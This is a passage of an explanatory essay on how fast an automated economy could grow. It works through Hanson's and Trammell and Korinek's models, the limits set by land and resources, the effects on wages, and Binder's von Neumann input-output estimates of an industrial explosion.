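g = (g_A + h g_H + m p)/(1 − k − m)

Here g_A and g_H are the growth rates of general technology and the human population, and h, k and m are the exponents on human work, ordinary capital and computers of both kinds. Hanson set g_A at 1% and g_H at 1.5%, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. When intelligent computers become cheap enough to compete with people, they take over labor's exponent of 0.25.

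| | h | m | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligent computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| People keep some jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Computers do all work | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Most of the rapid growth comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling once computers could replace people, the economy would grow by 1%/0.23, or 4.3% a year, no faster than before. If prices fell by 10% a year, it would grow by 16% a year.

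Growth of 45% also takes a great deal of saving. Hanson ignores depreciation and lets investment adjust to whatever the steady path requires. With η = 1 and a discount rate of 2%, people would have to invest about three quarters of output.

In the middle row, some customers prefer a human to a machine, perhaps for status. Growth is still 31% because, in a Cobb-Douglas function, human work never becomes a bottleneck. If σ between the human jobs and everything else were below 1, as in the task models, those jobs would eventually slow growth much further.

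Hanson also considered a version without the sudden switch, in which people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. Suppose the advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th-percentile job. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years, provided their price kept halving every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

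Results are much more extreme if technology improves with production experience. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth never settles at a steady rate. Hanson considered his main model the conservative one. He noted that his own projection from economic history gave a median date of about 2025 for a switch to doubling times of one to two years, though world output still takes about two decades to double.

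### An input that doesn't grow

Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input on his list multiplies output by 1.7 instead of 2, as if some other input with an exponent of 0.23 had stayed the same. Hanson doesn't name this input. He assumed diminishing returns so that growth would settle down instead of accelerating forever.

Growth after automation depends heavily on the fixed input's exponent. Hanson raised the other exponents by 20%, leaving only 0.08 for the fixed input, and slowed general technological progress enough to keep growth before automation about the same. With these values, output doubles in less than six months once computers do all the work.

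Trammell and Korinek make the fixed input explicit and call it land for short. When machines do all the work, output is approximately

Y = A K^α W^(1−α)

where W is the amount of land and, under competition, 1 − α is landowners' share of income. This is the Solow model with land in place of labor, so in the long run output again grows at the rate

g = g_A/(1 − α)

| Income share of the fixed input | Long-run growth when technology improves by 1% a year |
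|---|---|
| 67% (labor in the Solow model) | 1.5% |
| 23% (Hanson's missing input) | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2.5% | 40% |

If production required no land, a steady 1% improvement in technology would make growth accelerate forever, as in the AK model with rising A. Because land is required, growth instead settles at a constant rate, which at a land share of 5% is 13 times the rate in the Solow model.

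Growth can take a long time to reach its long-run rate. In the slow AK economy from earlier, where A and s are both 0.25 and 6% of capital wears out each year, capital at first grows at 0.25% a year. If land receives 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, capital growth takes about 125 years to reach 10%. In the fast economy, where A and s are both 0.5, capital growth starts at 19% and stays near that rate. How much machines produce and how much people save therefore determine growth for the first few generations, and land's share of income determines the long-run rate.

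### How far away the ceiling is

If technology stops improving, land eventually stops growth altogether. Take the fast economy again, with a land share of 5%. Output per unit of capital starts at 0.5 and falls as machines crowd onto the same land, in proportion to K^(−0.05). Capital stops growing when investment only just replaces worn-out machines, which happens when Y/K = δ/s = 0.12. Output per machine must therefore fall by a factor of 4.17, and capital must grow by a factor of

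4.17^(1/0.05) = 4.17^20 ≈ 2.5 × 10^12

By then output has risen about 600-billionfold.

That figure is not credible. Trammell and Korinek point out that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If each unit of output still needed as much energy as it does now, sunlight on Earth would limit output to somewhat more than 5,000 times its present level, which the fast economy would reach in about 66 years. A Cobb-Douglas function has no such limit, because it lets machines replace energy and land at the same proportional rate however scarce they become.

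Now suppose that σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, is 0.5 instead of 1. If capital is x times its present level and land's share is initially 5%, output is

1/(0.95/x + 0.05)

times its present level. Even with unlimited capital, output can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times what it is today. In the fast economy, depreciation stops it at 15 times. The next table shows where output stops for other combinations.

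| Initial land share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.8 times | 31 times | 26,000 times | 1.5 × 10^24 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 15 times | 2,000 times | 6 × 10^11 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7.8 times | 190 times | 380,000 times |

Halving the land share from 5% to 2.5% roughly doubles the final level when σ is 0.5. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the final level by 130. A small resource share today is therefore weak evidence that resources won't matter later. When σ is below 1, land's share rises as the number of machines grows. With σ = 0.5, a 5% share rises to 50% by the time output has grown tenfold, and to about 77% when growth stops.

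### What the resource share has done so far

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate the share of world income that goes to natural resources. They count fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. The share is now about 3%. It has stayed below 5% and shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled over the same period.

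They leave out urban land, which can be very valuable, because people could turn more land into cities. They think a high price for a city plot mostly reflects the buildings and people nearby. If an automated economy needed particular locations, such as those near ports or power lines, the relevant share could be higher than 3%.

The flat trend is also evidence about σ. In a CES function, with φ as the resource share and X as capital and labor combined, the ratio φ/(1 − φ) changes in proportion to (resources/X)^ρ. Capital and labor have grown much faster than the use of farmland, timber, water or wild fish, yet φ has hardly moved. Eden and Kuruc infer that ρ is close to zero and σ therefore close to 1. They have little confidence that this result holds for populations far larger than today's, and the same caution applies to a thousandfold increase in machines.

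Fifty years of data also can't distinguish a σ of 1 from one of 0.8. Suppose capital and labor together tripled while resources stayed the same. With a σ of 0.8, the resource share would rise from 3% to only 3.9%, and swings in fuel prices could easily hide a rise that small. But in the table above, the same difference in σ separates a final output of 2,000 times today's from one of 600 billion times.

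### Estimates for energy, materials and land

Direct estimates of σ are mostly lower, particularly over short periods. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found very little short-run substitution in US data between energy and the combination of capital and labor. Their companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), uses an elasticity of 0.02. When the price of oil rises, firms at first use almost as much of it as before, so energy's share of costs rises with the price.

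*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) reviews decades of research on energy, materials and land. Most estimates show that firms replace resources with capital or labor to some extent when resource prices rise, but few reliably establish whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. Many of the studies use old methods that can't separate the effect of prices from that of new technology. Cohen and colleagues consider only two studies reasonably reliable. One of them, on Canadian metal and cement plants, estimates the elasticity between capital and energy at 0.13 to 0.69 for metals and 0.16 to 0.53 for cement.

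They also looked at engineering evidence and concluded that substitution is probably low to moderate. Energy use per unit of industrial output has been falling by about 1–1.5% a year, but industry's total energy use still rose by 79% between 1973 and 2014. Farmers in rich countries already irrigate and fertilize their land intensively, so getting more food from each field may be expensive.

The estimates for land vary more. Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, used the timing of plagues in pre-industrial England, which suddenly left fewer workers for the same land, and found an elasticity significantly below 1. Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato's comparison of 67 countries, included in the review by Cohen and colleagues, gives 1.14. For housing, Ahlfeldt's research on Berlin, Chicago and Pittsburgh finds that many earlier estimates were too low and that the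 true elasticity is probably close to 1. Builders can save land by building upward, but a tall building still needs materials and energy.

The estimates differ partly because they measure σ at different scales. As Cohen and colleagues explain, a coal-fired power station can't replace its coal without a huge investment, but a country can replace the power station with wind turbines. A σ for the whole economy includes such changes, so it should be higher than one for a single plant. Still, few of these estimates justify the σ of exactly 1 that the formula g_A/(1 − α) requires.

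### Resource-saving technology

Halving the fuel an engine needs for the same work has the same effect as doubling the fuel supply. Economists represent this by multiplying the resource E by its own technology level, A_E, so that output depends on A_E × E. Output can rise as long as A_E does, even if E never grows and nothing can replace it.

Hassler and colleagues calculated A_E for fossil fuels from postwar US data. Until 1973 it barely changed, and energy use per worker rose along with output. Then the oil price jumped, energy-saving technology began to improve quickly, and energy use per worker fell. In their model, a fixed number of researchers work either on saving energy or on making capital and labor more productive. When energy becomes scarce, more of them work on saving it, which keeps its long-run share of costs fairly stable. The economy then looks almost Cobb-Douglas over decades,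 despite an elasticity of 0.02 from one year to the next.

In Casey's (2017) "putty-clay" model, designers can choose how much energy a new machine will need, but nobody can change it once the machine is built. Substitution away from energy is therefore low in the short run and higher in the long run, as new machines are added. Rapid growth would shorten this delay because more of the capital would be new. About a quarter of all capital is less than four years old with 2% growth and 5% depreciation, compared with almost two thirds with 19% growth and 6% depreciation.

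If σ is below 1 and the supply of a resource can't grow, long-run growth can't exceed the rate at which technology saves that resource. Industry has been cutting its energy needs by 1–1.5% a year, and at that rate growth would eventually be no faster than today's. But that pace reflects how cheap energy is, which leaves little to gain from saving it. In the calibration by Hassler and colleagues, energy efficiency would improve by 19% a year if every researcher worked on it. This figure extrapolates far beyond their data, and putting every researcher on energy would leave none to improve the economy's machines.

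An automated economy could also expand its supply of many resources for a long time, because today's energy use is very small compared with the energy in sunlight. Trammell and Korinek add that the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can keep extracting them if they have enough energy. But as ores became poorer and fuels were depleted, each ton would take more machinery to extract.

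### Is AK growth a knife edge?

The economist Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) makes the same objection as Solow did in 1994, that AK growth requires an exponent on capital of exactly 1. Since land's share of income isn't zero, the exponent in an automated economy is presumably below 1, and diminishing returns would eventually set in, though how soon is an open question.

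The next table shows how many years output takes to grow in the fast economy when technology never improves.

| Exponent on capital | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AK model) | 12 | 24 | 36 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 14 | 30 | 50 | 6 × 10^11 times |
| 0.90 | 16 | 39 | 76 | 380,000 times |
| 0.77 | 27 | 197 | never | 119 times |

Hammond is right that, over an infinite horizon, an exponent of 0.95 leads to a completely different outcome from an exponent of 1. Over the first thirty years, however, output reaches a given level only a few years later with the lower exponent. Even with Hanson's exponent of 0.77, output grows tenfold in 27 years.

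The objection is stronger when σ is below 1, because the exponent then falls as machines accumulate. With σ = 0.5 and an initial land share of 5%, the exponent falls from 0.95 to 0.5 by the time output has grown tenfold. This takes 22 years, during which output growth slows from 18% to less than 4% a year. The economy would still have had two decades of extraordinary growth, but its output would be close to its maximum.

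Hammond also gives Qatar as an example of diminishing returns. It can hire a practically unlimited number of migrant workers, so one more adds very little. But Qatar's other inputs don't grow with its migrant workforce, whereas in an automated economy nearly all inputs would grow together, and returns would diminish only because of the few that couldn't.

Hammond's other argument draws on work by Thomas Philippon in which total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If technology gains 1% of its initial level every year, it doubles in a century, and by then its growth rate has halved to 0.5%. With a land share of 5%, the economic growth rate it can sustain falls slowly, from 20% to 10% over that century. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. With the same land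 share, that would require technological progress of 1.5% a year for as long as the growth lasted.

### Why wages can fall

In the AK model, adding machines doesn't change a worker's wage, but once land is scarce, it can lower the wage. If a worker does the same work as some fixed number of machines, the wage is proportional to what one more machine adds to output, which falls as more machines share the same land. In the fast economy with a 5% land share and no technological progress, a thousandfold increase in capital lowers wages by 29%. By the time capital stops growing, wages have fallen by 76%.

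Technological progress doesn't necessarily raise wages. Trammell and Korinek show that if it makes workers and machines equally more productive, wages stagnate in the long run, because people build new machines until the return on capital falls back to its steady level. If it improves only the machines, wages fall as fast as the machines improve.

Workers do better if machines are imperfect substitutes for them. If land's share is constant and workers' own technology does not improve, wages are proportional to Y^(1−ρ/α), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines. Wages therefore rise with output only if α is greater than ρ, or equivalently if σ is below 1/(1 − α). This limit is 20 with a land share of 5% and about 4.3 with Hanson's fixed share of 23%. The table shows wages after output has grown a hundredfold.

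| σ between workers and machines | No fixed input | Fixed share 5% | Fixed share 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times today's | 8.9 times | 5 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 0.84 times |
| infinite | unchanged | 0.79 times | 0.25 times |

In Hanson's model wages fall much faster, mainly because the machines keep getting cheaper. Wages rise by 2.8% a year until intelligent computers are worth buying. They then fall in line with the yearly cost of a computer that does the same job, which halves every two years. The number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows by about 80% a year, much faster than output. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. People's incomes could still rise quickly if they kept a constant share of the capital.

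Trammell and Korinek point out that the same equations apply if the fixed input is not land but a skill that machines lack and most workers can't acquire. People with the skill then receive the landowners' share of income, while machines push down everyone else's pay. Trammell and Korinek cite David Hémous and Morten Olsen, who use a similar model to attribute rising wage inequality to automation.

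When land is the fixed input, its rent rises in proportion to output as long as its share of income is constant. After a hundredfold increase in output, a plot of land costs a hundred times as much to rent. A worker whose wage had risen 8.9-fold could afford many more manufactured goods, but only 9% as much land as before.

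## How fast today's industries could copy themselves: von Neumann's model with input-output data

In the AK model an economy grows at sA − δ, so forecasting growth requires a value for A, the yearly output of one unit of capital. But capital includes many kinds of equipment, such as steelworks and lathes, that can't substitute for one another, so the stock of machines can multiply only as fast as many industries can supply each other.

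### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate that speed in a 1937 paper, which appeared in English in 1945. His model economy has a list of production processes, each turning some goods into others in fixed proportions over one period. People can run any process at any scale, and all output goes back into production. A machine that survives the period counts as an output that is one period older.

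Von Neumann proved that there is a fastest rate, g*, at which all the goods in such an economy can grow together. This von Neumann growth rate also equals the interest rate at which the processes in use break even and no other process would make a profit.

Von Neumann assumed that the supply of labor could expand without limit as long as workers received food and other necessities, which he counted as inputs. This assumption fits robots, whose necessities are parts and electricity, much better than it fits human workers, because doubling the food supply doesn't double the number of people.

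### An economy of machines and steel

Suppose an economy has two industries, a steelworks and a machine works, and robots that cost nothing do all the work. Building a machine takes 10 tons of steel. Each machine in the steelworks makes 20 tons of steel a year, each machine in the machine works builds one machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To build one machine a year, this economy needs one machine in the machine works and half a machine in the steelworks, or 1.5 machines in total. Hence

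g* = 1/(1 + 10/20) − 0.10 = 0.57

The rate is continuously compounded, as are the other growth rates in this section, so the economy grows by 76% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. It does so only if a third of its machines make steel. Here are three ways to use 150 machines:

| Machines in steelworks | Machines in machine works | Steel made (tons a year) | Machines built | Machines worn out | Growth rate |
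|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 135 | 300 | 30 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 50 | 15 | 0.23 |

With too few machines in the steelworks, most of the machine works stands idle. With too many, steel piles up unused.

For many industries, the calculation uses three tables of numbers. For each unit of an industry's yearly output, U lists the goods it uses up, H the equipment and buildings it needs, and D the part of them that wears out in a year. If x lists the output of every industry and everything is reinvested, then

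x = Ux + Dx + gHx

If every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other, only one mix x with positive output in every industry satisfies this equation, and the corresponding g is g*.

### Fast growth hidden in a stagnant economy

The example can be extended to include houses and shops, measured by the number of machines that would cost as much to build. The economy then has capital worth 1,000 machines, of which 850 serve consumers and 150 make steel and machines. A tenth of this capital wears out each year, and the machine works builds 100 machines' worth, just enough to replace it. The economy therefore doesn't grow, although its g* is still 0.57.

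If the consumer services are worth as much as 250 machines a year, total output is 350, and output per unit of capital is 0.35. An AK model with A = 0.35 and full reinvestment would give a growth rate of 0.25, less than half of g*. Average output per unit of capital is low because it includes 850 units of capital that do not contribute to making more capital.

The same thing happens with real data. Rich countries own capital worth about three years of output, so A is about one third, and full reinvestment with 5% depreciation gives growth of about 28% a year. The industries that make machines, metals and buildings need much less capital per dollar of output than the economy as a whole, which includes a large stock of housing. These industries are close to what Rebelo called the core.

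In the CES calculations, today's machines produced only 11% of their value a year once they vastly outnumbered workers. If a cheap robot replaces each worker, the machines keep their full output.

### Leontief's tables

The numbers for U come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

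The US government surveys businesses every five years to make new input-output tables, and the latest complete set covers 2017. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, combined these tables with von Neumann's model in a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). His model covers 398 industries and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power stations. He added two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centers.

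If robots and AI cost nothing and plants run as they do now, g* is 0.61, and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, however. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, running around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. At that level of use g* is 0.85. Binder then subtracts the costs one after another:

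| Growth rate after including | Current use of plant | Emergency use | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At emergency use, the doubling time rises from ten months in the first row to a little over two years in the last. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between emergency use and use every hour of the year.

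These figures assume that a machine wears out at the same rate no matter how many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to use, free-labor growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and about 9 points lower for plants that never stop.

### Robots and computing

Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would produce $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Such robots don't exist yet. Current humanoids cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but they contain roughly the same materials as a car.

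The cost of computing is much less certain. Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and on that estimate would replace about 130 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed spans four orders of magnitude.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency use drops from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from less than 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast, but a fall of two fifths is significant by most standards, although Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold increase in these costs would not change the growth rate significantly.

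### Ore grades and fuel

Poorer ores could raise the cost of mining, and copper is an example. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that the ore mined would contain 0.37% copper if the economy doubled and 0.15% if it grew tenfold.

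Halving the ore grade doubles the rock a mine must process per ton of copper, so at a grade of 0.15%, copper mining needs about 3.3 times as much capital per ton. Below roughly 0.1%, requirements may rise much more steeply, because most of the remaining copper is scattered through ordinary rock as single atoms, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, and aluminum and iron are plentiful. Binder finds that poorer ores lower g* by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

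Fuel is a bigger problem. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Building the capital for an economy five times as large would take about 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, but only 1.5 trillion remain. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

Binder therefore also calculates g* for an economy that runs on electricity, using equipment costs projected for 2030. At emergency use, g* is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for today's energy sources. Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth considerably more than the table above suggests, because its "costlier mining and fuel" row only doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, which lowers g* to 0.70. One reader objected that four hours of batteries wouldn't keep a solar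 grid running reliably, and Binder agreed.

### Construction lags

A growing economy pays a price for slow construction. If a factory takes a year to start producing, its materials have to come from the smaller economy of a year earlier, where they took up a larger share of output. For an economy with a single good, where all capital arrives after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gτ) = g₀

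where g₀ is the growth rate without a delay. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which have about equal weight in the fastest mix, so τ is about 0.29 years. With g₀ = 0.70 the formula gives 0.59, the same as his full calculation.

The formula lowers the solar economy's estimated growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40 per year, which means a doubling time of about 21 months. Binder's article also puts doubling times without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

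A six-month delay is optimistic but not absurd. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Growth at emergency use is still 0.46 with two years for buildings and six months for equipment, before subtracting the extra cost of mining and fuel.

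Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If g₀ were ten times as high, at 7.0, the same delay of 0.29 years would limit growth to about 3.0, only five times the earlier rate.

### Consumption

People will not reinvest everything. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double about every 20 months, and so would its people's consumption. "Half" must mean half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, since the growth rate is exactly half the rate under full reinvestment. The last row of the table instead applies the saving rule for a long-lived investor, which gives somewhat slower growth.

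Binder expects saving to be high because countries and companies compete. Suppose two countries start at the same size with a g* of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first is more than twice as large as the second.

A reader asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that factories don't need consumers if their owners want more factories, and that an arms race or a grand project could use any amount of output. As in the stagnation models, growth depends on how much owners choose to consume, which can't be determined from input-output tables. Grilo (2026) makes a similar criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He thinks Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

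### Other countries

American industry isn't unusually good at copying itself. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries with data on 45 industries. Leaving out two with unreliable data, g* averages 0.54 and ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. (The two are Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the figures on capital look wrong.)

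The US rate is 0.54 in this comparison and 0.61 in the more detailed tables. Combining industries hides the ones that need little capital, so finer data would probably raise the other countries' figures too. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labor and less capital.

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure using other methods. It tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

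### Getting from today's industries to the fastest mix

No country could start growing at g* as soon as machines could do all work, because its mix of output would first have to change. In the mix that grows fastest, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 4.7%.

For example, suppose consumers in the stagnant economy with 1,000 machines give up 10 of the 85 machines a year that replace worn-out houses and shops, and the steelworks and machine works get them instead. These two industries take four years to double because they start with so little to invest. The next doubling takes 1.8 years, and later ones approach the 1.2 years that g* implies. Meanwhile, consumers lose only about 5% of their houses and shops.

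Binder simulated the change for 71 American industries, with a planner who expands the economy as fast as possible while keeping consumption of every good at or above its present level. He follows electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities take longer:

| Assumptions | Years to first doubling of utilities | Further years to second doubling |
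|---|---|---|
| Current use of plant, no delays | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Emergency use, no delays | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Emergency use, half-year delays, at most half of output invested | 4.3 | 2.3 |

In his summary, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in the next two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

The planner knows the best path in advance and follows it from the first day, which no real group of investors could do. Binder also starts from an economy that already knows how to build automated factories. Both assumptions bias the model toward fast growth, but he mentions one bias toward slow growth, since much of the shift toward capital goods might take place before automation is complete. The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler model, an automated sector that receives 13%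 of national output as investment catches up with the rest of the economy in about five years, and one that receives only 0.1% catches up in about twelve.

### Changing the recipes

All these results are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, labor would be cheap relative to capital, so other methods would be better. Making more processes available cannot lower von Neumann's growth rate, since producers don't have to use them.

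In the third part of his series, Binder looks for improvements that need no new inventions. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Removing these raises g* to 0.88 at emergency use. This figure includes construction delays, which Binder assumes are shorter because robots work around the clock. Companies could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year, because by the end of its life it is a negligible part of the capital stock. Together with better management and a shift from machinery toward robot labor, these changes raise g* to about 1.3.

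Older methods would also raise g*. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with machines, which has raised output per worker but lowered output per unit of capital. By Binder's calculation, free-labor g* has more than halved over that period. He had a computer program choose the best available method for each of 97 goods from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combining the result with most of the other improvements gives a g* of about 1.7 to 1.8.

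His central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months, before consumption. The evidence for this range is weaker than for the original estimate. The largest possible savings from short-lived equipment rest on the AI model Claude's guesses about each type of machine rather than on measurements. The more goods from different decades the program compares, the less certain we can be that they are the same goods.

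### How fast could energy systems copy themselves?

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* turns from existing methods to physical limits. A power system can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build another like it. If producing that energy takes T years, called the payback time, growth can't exceed 1/T per year. With today's solar panels supplying all energy, the payback time for electricity is 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. Other industries lower the limit to 0.48 per year.

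Binder then designs a solar power system to be copied quickly rather than to last. It has extremely thin panels made of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers don't yet use at scale, and its parts last one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

Building the factories takes energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less each factory produces before another must be built. In Binder's model, the energy for factories adds 154g days to the payback time of 10.4 days, where g is the growth rate per day. Setting g(10.4 + 154g) = 1 gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in construction and supply lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

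This is a limit for one industry, not a forecast for an economy. Even if energy were free, today's other industries would still limit g* to about 1.5. Binder thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, could be harder to speed up than power. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites the study as the only public engineering analysis its writers know of that starts from explicit assumptions about AI.

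### What the tables leave out

Binder counts equipment and buildings as capital but not land, and his figures on solar power suggest when land would limit growth. Covering all the world's land with the fast-copying panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, 333 times the 18 terawatts people use today. That is a little more than eight doublings, so an economy that doubled every two years would get there in 17 years, and people would object to covering so much land long before then. Solar-powered growth on Earth could therefore continue at g* for a decade or so, but not for a century.

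The tables are in dollars, although von Neumann's model concerns physical quantities. This doesn't affect g* when each industry sells a single product. In the two-industry example, doubling the price of steel doubles the dollars of steel in each machine but halves the number of machines needed for a dollar's worth of steel, so the two changes cancel. Using dollars does cause problems when one industry sells many different products. A dollar spent on "machinery" in a fast-growing economy would buy different machines from a dollar spent today, and those machines might need more capital to make.

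Some readers of the series thought advanced computer chips would be the hardest thing to double every year, because chip plants are complicated and slow to build. Binder, writing as djbinder, answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that a planner can allow for long delays by starting more plants. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Such a bottleneck would probably be missed, because capital figures exist for only about 70 groups of industries. Binder gives each of the 398 industries its group's average, so a chip plant appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than other electronics factories.

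If human-level AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as Binder assumes, replacing each worker would require over $3 million of equipment. Binder grants that this would slow growth substantially but expects the effect not to last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. That is reasonable, though it relies on technological progress, which the rest of the calculation excludes.

The calculation also requires machines to do every job in the core industries, though not in consumer services. Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labor became scarce. That is close to the threshold in the task models, and like those models, the estimate assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs.

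Finally, Binder treats the United States as a closed economy. The input-output tables include imported parts and materials in American companies' purchases, so the model assumes that American industry could make them at a similar cost. That is a strong assumption for some minerals and electronics. A model of the whole world wouldn't need it, because the world has no imports, but nobody has tables this detailed for the world.

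### Why physical output and GDP can diverge

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP. He argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, and that prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. When a good becomes plentiful and its price collapses, its weight can shrink. Suppose people at first spend half their money on machine-made goods, whose output grows at 0.59 a year, and half on services that only humans can provide, whose output doesn't grow. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

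| Quantity of machine-made goods | Year | Their share of spending | Growth rate of real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 9% | 0.05 |
| 100 times | 7.8 | 1% | 0.006 |

Factories never slow down, but growth in real consumption almost stops. In eight years, the quantity of goods rises a hundredfold, while measured real consumption only doubles. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could even fall during full automation that would ordinarily be called explosive.

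GDP also includes investment, which would support GDP growth in a country that kept building. If new machines and factories made up half of all spending and grew at 0.59, GDP would grow at 0.30 or more, however slowly consumption rose. New products add another difficulty because they have no earlier price for comparison. In Epoch AI's podcast interview *Economics of AI*, Trammell says real GDP "is not a quantity".

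## When machines also do the research: the semi-endogenous model

Binder's growth rates hold technology fixed. In the earlier models where technology improved, its rate of improvement was usually set from outside the model. But machines that can do every job can also do research. More output is then used to build more machines, which find better technology, which raises output again. Whether this loop produces hyperbolic growth depends on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last.

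### Why growth has needed more and more researchers

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified a well-known model by Paul Romer to fit the record of industrial countries. The research equation in its usual form is

g_A = c A^(−β) R^λ

where g_A is the yearly growth rate of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make half as much percentage progress once technology has doubled.

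In Romer's model β is 0 and λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles growth. US data contradict this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the effective number of researchers as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Technology, measured as total factor productivity, grew somewhat more slowly at the end of the period than at the start, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 41.

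For technology to grow steadily, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, and therefore

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

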